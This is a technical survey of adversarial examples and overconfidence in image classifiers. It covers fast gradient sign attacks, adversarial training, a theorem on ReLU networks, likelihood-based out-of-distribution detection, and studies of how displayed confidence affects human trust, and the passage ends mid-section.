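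Random noise fails because its effects mostly cancel. If the attacker added or subtracted 0.1 at random, about half the changes would raise the logit and half would lower it, so the average shift would be zero. If all the weights had size 0.05, the typical shift would be ε × m × √n = 0.14, or one twenty-eighth of 3.92. The probability of a 7 would move from 0.12 to about 0.11 or 0.13.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and 99% after they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by that pixel's weight.

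Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), following earlier work by Tanay and Griffin, argue in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* that although the shift in the formula grows with n, larger images aren't necessarily more vulnerable, because the ordinary score grows with n too. If the picture of the 3 had four times as many pixels, with weights of the same average size, its logit might be −8 rather than −2. The attacker's shift would be 15.68 rather than 3.92, so she would be no better off relative to the score she had to overcome. They conclude that linear behaviour alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples.

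This objection seems right about the role of image size, but the arithmetic still holds for any particular classifier. The outcome depends on whether ordinary images have scores that are small compared with ε × m × n. They often do, because the contributions of the pixels in a real image largely cancel, while an attacker can choose changes whose contributions all have the same sign.

### The fast gradient sign method

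A deep network isn't linear, but developers tend to build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that the same attack would work on them if each pixel's weight were replaced by an estimate of that pixel's effect. This is the fast gradient sign method. The change to the image, η, is

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

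Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and θ are the network's weights. J is the loss that training minimizes, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 for pixels the attacker should brighten and −1 for those she should darken, and ε sets how much each pixel changes. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, but she only has to do so once.

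With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6%. A high error rate doesn't always come with high confidence. On altered MNIST digits, softmax regression misclassified 99.9% with an average confidence of 79.3%, and a radial basis function network misclassified 55.4% with an average confidence of 1.2%.

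The changes to the digits were easy to see, at a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this on the grounds that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits without trouble. On ImageNet, they changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with an invisible step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store.

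The mistakes are confident partly because the method takes the whole permitted step instead of stopping when the answer changes. As ε varied for a picture of a 4, the logits changed almost linearly, and the classifier stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. A larger step in that direction widened the gap between the logits of the wrong and right classes, which the softmax turned into a probability close to 1 for the wrong class.

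### Why one attack fools several networks

This experiment suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its exact size. If so, a change aimed at one network can also fool another that responds to similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues think that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Different samples of handwritten digits lead to similar weights, and so to similar weaknesses. An attacker who can't see a company's classifier can therefore train her own, make adversarial examples against it and send them to the company's classifier.

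To test their linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to softmax regression. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which behaves less linearly, the figure was 54.3%. Chance agreement would be about 11% if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits. Comparing with chance somewhat overstates the support for the linear explanation, because some digits look alike and any two classifiers might confuse a 4 with a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues say their explanation accounts for a large share of the shared mistakes, but not all.

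Transfer also limits what a user can gain by consulting several networks. Averaging five networks improved the ranking of ordinary predictions in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, but averaging gave little protection against adversarial examples when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting weights. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool it as a whole, compared with 89.4% for the single network above. It still misclassified 87.9% of the examples designed to fool just one of its members. Averaging removes errors that differ from one network to the next, but these networks mostly shared the weakness that the attack exploited.

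### Training on adversarial examples

The main defense against these attacks is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' version, half of the training loss comes from the original images and half from altered copies. The procedure makes new copies as the weights change, so that they always target the current network.

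The table compares four ways of training maxout networks on MNIST, all tested on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25.

| Training images | Errors | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| With ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| With a random change of up to ε in each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Originals and adversarial examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

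Training on random noise barely helped, as expected from the linear argument. Random noise hardly changes the logits, so the network learns little about the perturbations that do change them.

Adversarial training cut the number of mistakes per 1,000 altered digits from 894 to 179. On ordinary digits, a larger network trained this way averaged 0.78% errors, compared with 0.94% for the original network. But average confidence on the remaining mistakes with altered digits was still 81.4%, so a user would have had little warning. The training objective rewards giving the right label a high probability on altered images, but it doesn't directly train the network to keep its confidence low when an attack still succeeds.

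The 17.9% also comes from a weak attack. Researchers now usually test networks with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient each time and moves the image back within the limit ε if a step takes it outside. They also train on examples made this way, since a network that resists one large step may not resist many small ones.

A network that resists small changes to its input can still be confident about rubbish. Galloway and colleagues took publicly available networks that Madry and colleagues had trained with projected gradient descent. They started from random noise and took 100 small steps to raise the probability of a chosen class. The networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 became 100% confident in every class tried. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable, but a few looked a little like a 3, a 4 or a 7, so the training may have slightly increased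 the evidence needed for a confident prediction.

### Are robust networks less overconfident?

Adversarial training looks better in a much larger comparison, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, with networks of the same designs that had no adversarial training. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, as measured by average confidence on wrong predictions.

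On CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent, the robust networks had a mean calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.68 for the standard ones. On unaltered images, the figures were 0.19 and 0.67. The 0.67 is puzzling because standard networks of these kinds classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an overconfident network with that accuracy can't have an average gap between confidence and accuracy of more than 0.1. The study's formula allows versions that give large gaps extra weight, which might explain the discrepancy. The difference between the two groups is therefore more informative than the values themselves.

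The robust networks were less confident in general, so their low confidence on mistakes doesn't by itself show that their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Under projected gradient descent, their confidence did separate the two, whereas the standard networks tended to be more confident when they were wrong. On unaltered images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups.

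Grabinski and colleagues also tried an attack that changes pixels at random within the limit until the answer flips, unlike the attacks usually used to train robust networks. On this attack, the standard networks' confidence revealed errors almost as well as the robust networks' did. The researchers suspect that robust networks have adapted too closely to the attacks in their training data. If so, a user can't count on low confidence to reveal a new type of attack. The researchers had few ImageNet networks, so they drew no general conclusion about them.

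In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) examined ImageNet more widely but measured calibration only on unaltered images. In three pairs of networks like those in the earlier study, they found the same advantage, with a calibration error of 0.09 for the robust networks and 0.27 for the standard ones. Across 11 more varied pairs, adversarial training made calibration slightly worse, raising the average error from 0.0056 to 0.0068 on a different scale. The evidence for this increase is weak (p < 0.2), but it suggests that the benefit for calibration depends on which networks one compares.

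### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made image classifiers much harder to fool, but even the best still fail often under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust networks, the newest from 2024, on the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests them with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The table shows the most robust network for each collection, next to the best accuracy of any standard network.

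| Images and limit | Robust network, unaltered images | Robust network, under attack | Best standard network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks still change even the best network's answers from right to wrong on about 18% of all images. The robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, so the improvement on MNIST, which came without a loss of accuracy, has not carried over to harder collections. Part of the gap in the table comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with standard ones of the same or a closely related design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

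For each network, RobustBench records accuracy with and without attacks, along with its design and training data, but not its confidence. A network that is 99% confident in all its mistakes gets the same score as an equally accurate one that is 20% confident in its mistakes. The second would be much safer in a system that passes uncertain cases to a person.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many methods of adversarial training by how many errors would remain if a system rejected its most uncertain predictions first. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the ranking of predictions by uncertainty worse. A user who chooses a defence from an accuracy leaderboard could therefore get fewer mistakes but have less chance of catching those that remain.

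Sournac and colleagues propose a method that trains a network's uncertainty as well as its answer. The network gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence. To get probabilities, the method adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total. With three classes, evidence of 9, 0 and 0 becomes 10, 1 and 1, so the leading class gets a probability of 0.83. With no evidence for any class, each gets one third. During training, an attack searches for the small change to the image that distorts these amounts most, and the network learns to keep them close to those for the original image. In their tests, this gave a better combination of accuracy and ranking than existing methods, but the same group designed both the method and the benchmark.

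CLIP matches images with captions and can be used as a classifier. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that attacks often made it both less accurate and less uncertain. On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 1/255 per colour value were enough to do this. The usual defence trains CLIP to match an altered image with its correct caption, without accounting for how well the image matches the other captions. Lu and colleagues trained it to preserve the whole pattern of matches and their overall strength. This improved calibration under attack and kept accuracy competitive with other defences.

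Models that answer questions about images inherit this weakness if they use CLIP to process the image. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model of this type, whose performance falls close to zero under strong attacks. Adversarial training of the whole model made it worse with and without attacks. It helped only after they replaced CLIP with an image component already adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions. The replacement alone raised accuracy under attack by 11.7% on questions about images, compared with earlier defences, and added 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people.

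Randomly transforming each image before giving it to the unprotected model worked about as well as using these robust models. But the attacker in this test didn't know about the transformations, so the result is little evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who plans for them.

Malik and colleagues report scores for captions and answers, but not the model's confidence in the ones it still gets wrong. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that small changes to an image can make a model's confidence misleading even when its answer stays the same, so accuracy can't replace a measurement of confidence.

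## Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Larger adversarial changes tend to make a classifier more confident in its mistakes, but confidence can also rise when nobody has chosen the direction of the change. Suppose a classifier's logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, with no added constants. Multiplying every pixel value by 5 then multiplies every logit, and every gap between logits, by 5. The table shows the effect on an input with logits (2, 1, 0).

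| Input multiplied by | Logits | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| 5 | (10, 5, 0) | 0.993 |
| 10 | (20, 10, 0) | 0.99995 |

Enlarging the input adds no new evidence for the leading class, because the input's values stay in the same proportions.

If an input moves far enough in a straight line, a linear classifier's confidence eventually rises for any starting point and almost any direction. This happens because the gap between any two logits changes at a constant rate along the line. Confidence may fall at first if the line leads towards a boundary between two classes, but once the input has crossed the last boundary, the gap between the leading logit and the others grows steadily. The only exceptions are directions in which the two leading logits change at exactly the same rate.

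### The theorem for ReLU networks

Many deep networks consist of linear pieces. Their most common building block is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with two classes takes a single number x, and the first logit exceeds the second by

ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 2 the gap is 2, and the network gives the first class a probability of 0.88. At x = 3 the gap is 0 and the classes are tied. At x = 5 the gap is −4 and the second class has probability 0.98. At x = 10 the gap is −14 and that probability is 0.999999. The bend at x = 2 reversed the gap's trend and is the last one, so confidence keeps rising from x = 3 onwards.

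Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence far from the training data is a general property of ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region l, its logits are V_l x + a_l, where the matrix V_l has one row of weights per class and a_l is a list of constants. If no V_l has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the highest class probability the network gives on the scaled input αx approaches 1 as α grows without limit.

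The proof has two steps. The points αx form a ray, and the first step shows that the ray eventually enters a region it never leaves. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a straight path can't leave a region and come back. With finitely many regions, the path must end in one of them. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of weights for class k. If class k has the largest v_k · x, its lead over any other class j is

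α(v_k − v_j) · x + a_k − a_j

which grows without limit as α does. The probability of class k is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes, so it approaches 1.

The condition about identical rows excludes networks in which two logits rise at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network, and the proof needs the condition only for the leading class.

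Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by 2 only means that the input has to move about twice as far to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the predictions far from the training data have the highest confidence.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or similar units, and max or average pooling. It doesn't cover transformers such as ViT-B/16, whose attention and normalization steps aren't piecewise linear. It therefore doesn't explain why nearly blank images fooled ViT-B/16.

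### Inside the permitted range

They would need one anyway, because the theorem requires inputs αx that can grow without limit, and an image file can only store pixel values from 0 to 1.

Hein and colleagues tested this effect by multiplying images of uniform random noise by larger and larger α until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. Uniform noise already contains pixels close to full brightness, so even an α of 1.5 pushes some of them above the maximum value of 1. The researchers then clipped the images by setting every value above 1 back to 1. The networks were still more than 95% confident about 98.7% of the clipped images on MNIST and at least 99.8% on the other three collections.

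This shows that valid images can produce the same overconfidence, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because clipping moves the image off the ray. When α is 8.1, about 88% of the values exceed 1 and are clipped to exactly 1. The picture becomes mostly white with darker specks, and looks more like the nearly blank fooling images than like static.

Nguyen and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't require images to be arbitrarily far from the training data. Their networks learn only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, and so divide the whole space of possible images among the classes. There are about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST's size with 256 brightness levels, but only 60,000 training images. Nearly all of the region assigned to the digit 5 therefore lies outside the area that real 5s occupy. An image in this region that is far from the boundaries with other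 digits may get high confidence without looking like a 5.

Nguyen and colleagues present this as their leading hypothesis and illustrate it with a diagram, not measurements. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) add examples from a second network, which they trained to generate images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class. For every class in four image datasets, they show images that look nothing like the training data but are classified confidently. They don't report how often the method succeeds.

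Confidence rises with distance from the decision boundary only if the gaps between logits keep growing, as they tend to do in a network made of linear pieces. A large region isn't enough by itself, because a classifier of ten digits could assign a vast region to the 5s with a probability of 0.11, against just under 0.1 for each of the other digits. The two accounts therefore seem complementary, since linearity explains why the gaps grow and the size of the regions explains why there is so much room for them to grow among valid images.

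### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network shows what happens when the gaps shrink instead. It compares the input with stored points and responds only near them. In the version that Hein and colleagues analysed, the logit of class k is a sum over the N training images x_1 to x_N:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The weight α_kl determines how strongly training image l counts for or against class k, and γ determines how fast its influence fades with distance. Far from every training image, all the exponentials are close to 0, so the logits are too, and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

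Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training image. For each pair of classes, add up the differences between their weights, ignoring signs, and call the largest of these totals A. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

For example, with ten classes, A = 100 and γ = 1, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is at least 2.64 away from all the training images. An RBF network must also assign every input to some class, so its regions are as oversized as any other classifier's. This is further evidence that large regions alone don't cause overconfidence.

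The experiments agree with the theory. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested made no errors on Gaussian noise, and its average confidence in its mistakes on adversarial digits was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. (Confidence could fall this low because the network had a separate output for each digit, which falls towards 0 with distance.)

RBF networks generalize poorly. An RBF unit compares pixels with a stored pattern, so a 7 that has moved slightly to the left may be as far from the pattern as a different digit. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, including unusual 7s but also rubbish. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both in deep RBF networks and other designs with quadratic units, but every version that resisted adversarial changes had a high error rate even on its own training images.

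### Training for low confidence on outliers

Developers can keep the linear pieces and train the network to be unsure about outliers. Hein and colleagues did this with a method called CEDA, which adds a term to the training loss that penalizes a high top probability on noise images. Half of each training batch consisted of real images and the other half of noise, which they made by blurring random pixels or shuffled training images. A stronger version, ACET, applies adversarial training to the noise. It first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and then penalizes the confidence on the result.

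The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

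The repair did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. It also worked on house numbers, which the network had never seen in training. But it did not help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs of other objects look much like those in CIFAR-10.

The method guarantees nothing beyond the noise used in training, because the networks still consist of linear pieces and the theorem still applies. For CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. The SVHN network trained with ACET was still more than 95% confident about half of the clipped images.

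Other researchers use real images as outliers, a method known as outlier exposure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. It became better at detecting most collections of unfamiliar objects, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also became less accurate on CIFAR-10 and lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions. Training it to be unsure about unusual images evidently also made it unsure about unusual images of familiar objects.

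An extra class for outliers has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Outputs that depend on distance

The guarantee for RBF networks is based on distance in pixels, which is a poor measure of similarity. A natural compromise is to compute an embedding with a deep network and make confidence fall with distance from the training embeddings. The RBF argument then guarantees low confidence for any input whose embedding is far from all the training embeddings, but a rubbish image's embedding may still be close to one of them. If the network gives a cactus the same embedding as a cat, no rule that uses only embeddings can tell them apart. In 2018, Hein and colleagues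 called a guarantee like the one for RBF networks an important open problem for neural networks.

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the network to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from a class average and gives less weight to directions in which embeddings normally vary a lot. These scores separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

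Better networks help, but slowly. To estimate how much information the embeddings contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector couldn't train on the unfamiliar ones. Even with a very large network, DINOv2's ViT-G/14, this classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call the shortfall irreducible, which goes too far, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. New classes that resemble the old ones are also harder to detect than static would be.

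### A Bayesian last layer

Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian treatment instead uses a distribution of weights that fit the training data and averages their predictions. Doing this for only the last layer takes little computation. A common method, the Laplace approximation, places a bell curve around that layer's trained weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

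With two classes, the gap between the logits eventually grows at a constant rate along a ray away from the data, and this rate depends on the last-layer weights. Suppose the rate is normally distributed across the distribution of weights, with mean m and standard deviation s. Far enough out, almost every set of weights gives one class a probability close to 1. The averaged confidence therefore approaches the share of the distribution that predicts the leading class, which is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If m and s are equal, this is 0.84, whereas the confidence from a single set of weights would approach 1.

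The method guarantees that confidence stays below 1 however far the input is from the training data, but confidence can still be high. If m is three times s, the limit is 0.9987. More training data weakens the guarantee. Four times as much data typically halves s, which would raise a limit of 0.84 to 0.98.

Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to the embeddings of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the distribution of weights narrowed, and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of an ordinary last layer. They conclude that uncertainty about a model's weights is the wrong thing to measure, because it would vanish with unlimited data even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

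Their conclusion is convincing for a linear last layer, which uses the same weights everywhere, so data from one area determine its behaviour in all the others. It is less convincing for Bayesian models in general. A Gaussian process, for example, can base its predictions mostly on nearby data, and it then stays uncertain far from any data.

### Could a model of p(x) reject rubbish?

Nguyen and colleagues suggested keeping the classifier unchanged and adding a generative model as a second check. A generative model learns which images are common as well as which labels they have, so it can estimate p(x), the probability of the image. If a fooling image has a low p(x), a system could discount the classifier's confidence in it. Nguyen's team couldn't test this on ImageNet in 2014 because generative models didn't yet scale to such large images.

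Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative classifier of digits, the MP-DBM, which misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. Generative training therefore doesn't prevent the mistakes, but the proposal remains open because they didn't report whether the altered digits had a low p(x).

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption behind it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They mostly used Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a reversible network that turns an image into numbers resembling bell-curve noise. The density of that noise, combined with how much the network stretches the space around the image, gives an exact probability density for the image, which can exceed 1. They reported this density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

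| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

In both cases, the model assigned a higher probability density to images from a different dataset than to images like its training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value totals about 3,300 bits. The typical house-number image therefore had a density around 2^3300 times that of the typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A system that rejected images with a low p(x) would reject the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

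The reversal also occurred with two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than SVHN images. Images of a single constant colour got the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A p(x) filter would therefore probably accept the black rectangles with scattered dots that fool newer classifiers.

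### Explanations for the reversal

The reversal can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose the real data consist of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned this distribution exactly. If foreign data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the model gives a typical foreign example a density about e^1520 times that of a typical real one. The density is highest where every value is 0, but real examples are almost never near that point. Nearly all of them lie about 55 (the square root of 3,072) away from it, in a region called the typical set.

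Nalisnick and colleagues think that something similar happens with images. The house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Using an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, they showed that this lower variance should raise the density the model assigns to SVHN, whatever the network's weights. Consistent with this, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey made it more probable under the model.

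*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) puts the point more generally. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of foreign ones and P_θ the model. The average log-density of familiar images minus that of foreign images is

D(Q‖P_θ) − D(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which is higher for more varied data, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly the model fits a distribution. For a detector to work, the total must be positive. If the foreign images are much simpler than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh the other terms, even if the model fits the familiar images well.

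According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some other researchers blame errors in the model rather than the typical set, and others argue that p(x) mostly reflects low-level features that different image collections share. Under the formula, these accounts seem compatible. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs presumably contains almost no house numbers, so for a perfect model D(Q‖P_θ) would be very large and the detector would work. The entropy term can outweigh this divergence only because the real model gives house numbers substantial probability, as would a model that has mainly learned that images are smooth.

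*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house-number images. Noise with a standard deviation of little more than 0.01 raised the AUROC of Glow's density from very low to nearly 1. A model of p(x) can therefore be good at rejecting static but bad at rejecting blank or simple images.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking inputs by the density of familiar data is optimal for detecting foreign inputs if the foreign inputs are spread uniformly over the space. Images spread uniformly over pixel space look like static. The result doesn't cover images of house numbers, which occupy a tiny part of that space.

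Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. Whether x is more likely to come from somewhere else depends on the ratio of its density among foreign inputs to its density among familiar ones, and p(x) gives only the second density. In one experiment, they modelled the embeddings of ImageNet photographs with one bell curve per class and then deliberately made the fit worse. Detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as the fit worsened, so a better model of the familiar data is not always a better detector.

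### Density models in 2025 and 2026

Density also depends on how one measures the input. Replacing each brightness by its square stretches some parts of the space and compresses others, which can reverse which of two images has the higher density. Järve and colleagues modeled the density of embeddings from a ResNet-18 classifier instead of pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.93, so the best-known reversal disappeared. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the average AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 for similar foreign images and 0.64 to 0.71 for very different ones. A single bell curve did better, with 0.71 for the similar images and 0.77 for the very different ones. Järve and colleagues suspect that their density model was too small for 200 classes.

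Most corrections to pixel densities help with some pairs of image collections and hurt with others. Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on a flow called ResFlow. In the table, CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that the method ranks images from other collections as more familiar than images from the collection the flow was trained on.

| Method | CIFAR-10 familiar, SVHN foreign | SVHN familiar, CIFAR-10 foreign | CelebA familiar, CIFAR-10 foreign |
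|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.582 |
| Density corrected for image complexity | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.574 |
| Closeness to the typical set | 0.934 | 0.990 | 0.597 |
| Ratio of two models' densities | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.183 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.992 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |

Reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.026 into an excellent 0.974, but it would ruin the result in the second column. The backwards ranking may also be largely a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes it as rare in tabular data.

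Kim and Yoon's method uses a network already trained on ImageNet to compare each image's embedding with stored embeddings of the familiar data. It then adds noise to the image, with more noise for less similar images, and uses a flow to measure the density of the result. Noise lowers the density, so unfamiliar images get lower scores. The method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, with an AUROC of 0.994 for the first pair. Embedding similarity without a density model scored 0.995.

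The flow can improve the score when the similarity is less informative. Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately (AUROC 0.76), and the full method scored between 0.78 and 0.82. But they ran this test with SVHN as the familiar data, where density alone already scored above 0.99.

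## Whether people are misled by confident outputs

A classifier that labels an image of static with 0.99 confidence misleads a user only if she believes it. Nguyen and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues measured classifiers' confidence but not how people interpret it, so the claim that confident outputs mislead users needs separate evidence. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) remarked that surprisingly little research had tested people on such images.

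Most of that evidence comes from experiments on ordinary inputs. It addresses whether a displayed confidence changes what people do and whether they notice when the confidence is unwarranted. The first question matters because an inflated number is harmless if everyone ignores it.

### How a displayed confidence changes decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, giving their own answer before choosing between it and the model's. They gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half saw the model's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of 10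 it was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%.

Participants who didn't see the model's confidence relied on it about equally often in every confidence band. Those who saw the confidence relied on the model significantly more when it was above 80%, and seemingly a little less when it was below 60%. Confidence had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to accept the model's prediction without seeing the prediction.

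But the final decisions were no more accurate. On these cases, participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better in every confidence band. Low confidence therefore gave participants no good reason to prefer their own answers, because they found the same cases hard too. At high confidence they seldom disagreed with the model, so they had little to gain by following it more. Displayed confidence might help more when the user knows something the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling participants so, but this didn't change how much participants relied on the model.

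The model in this experiment was well calibrated, so participants were right to take its confidence seriously. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have distrusted inflated confidence scores. Participants learned after every case whether the model had been right, which might eventually have shown them that scores were inflated. Users of real systems seldom get such prompt feedback.

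Confidence that is too low can also mislead people. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared overconfident, well-calibrated and underconfident AI advice in two experiments. In both, underconfidence led people to disregard good advice, so they gained less accuracy from the AI. Making every prediction look less certain would therefore lead people to disregard some good advice.

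### Whether people notice bad advice

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, tested how people respond when a model is often wrong. They showed 175 adults pictures and asked them to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to decide which of two crowds was larger. The model's advice came from real networks that were right on 72% to 93% of such questions, but the researchers chose the questions so that half the advice was wrong. Participants answered some questions without advice, some with advice alone, and some with advice and short videos about the model. One video gave the model's probabilities for the two animals, or its estimates of the two crowds' sizes.

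Half of the wrong advice came with a warning sign. For animals, the network gave both options very low, nearly equal probabilities. For crowds, at least one picture was dark, blurry or damaged. The table shows how often participants rejected the advice.

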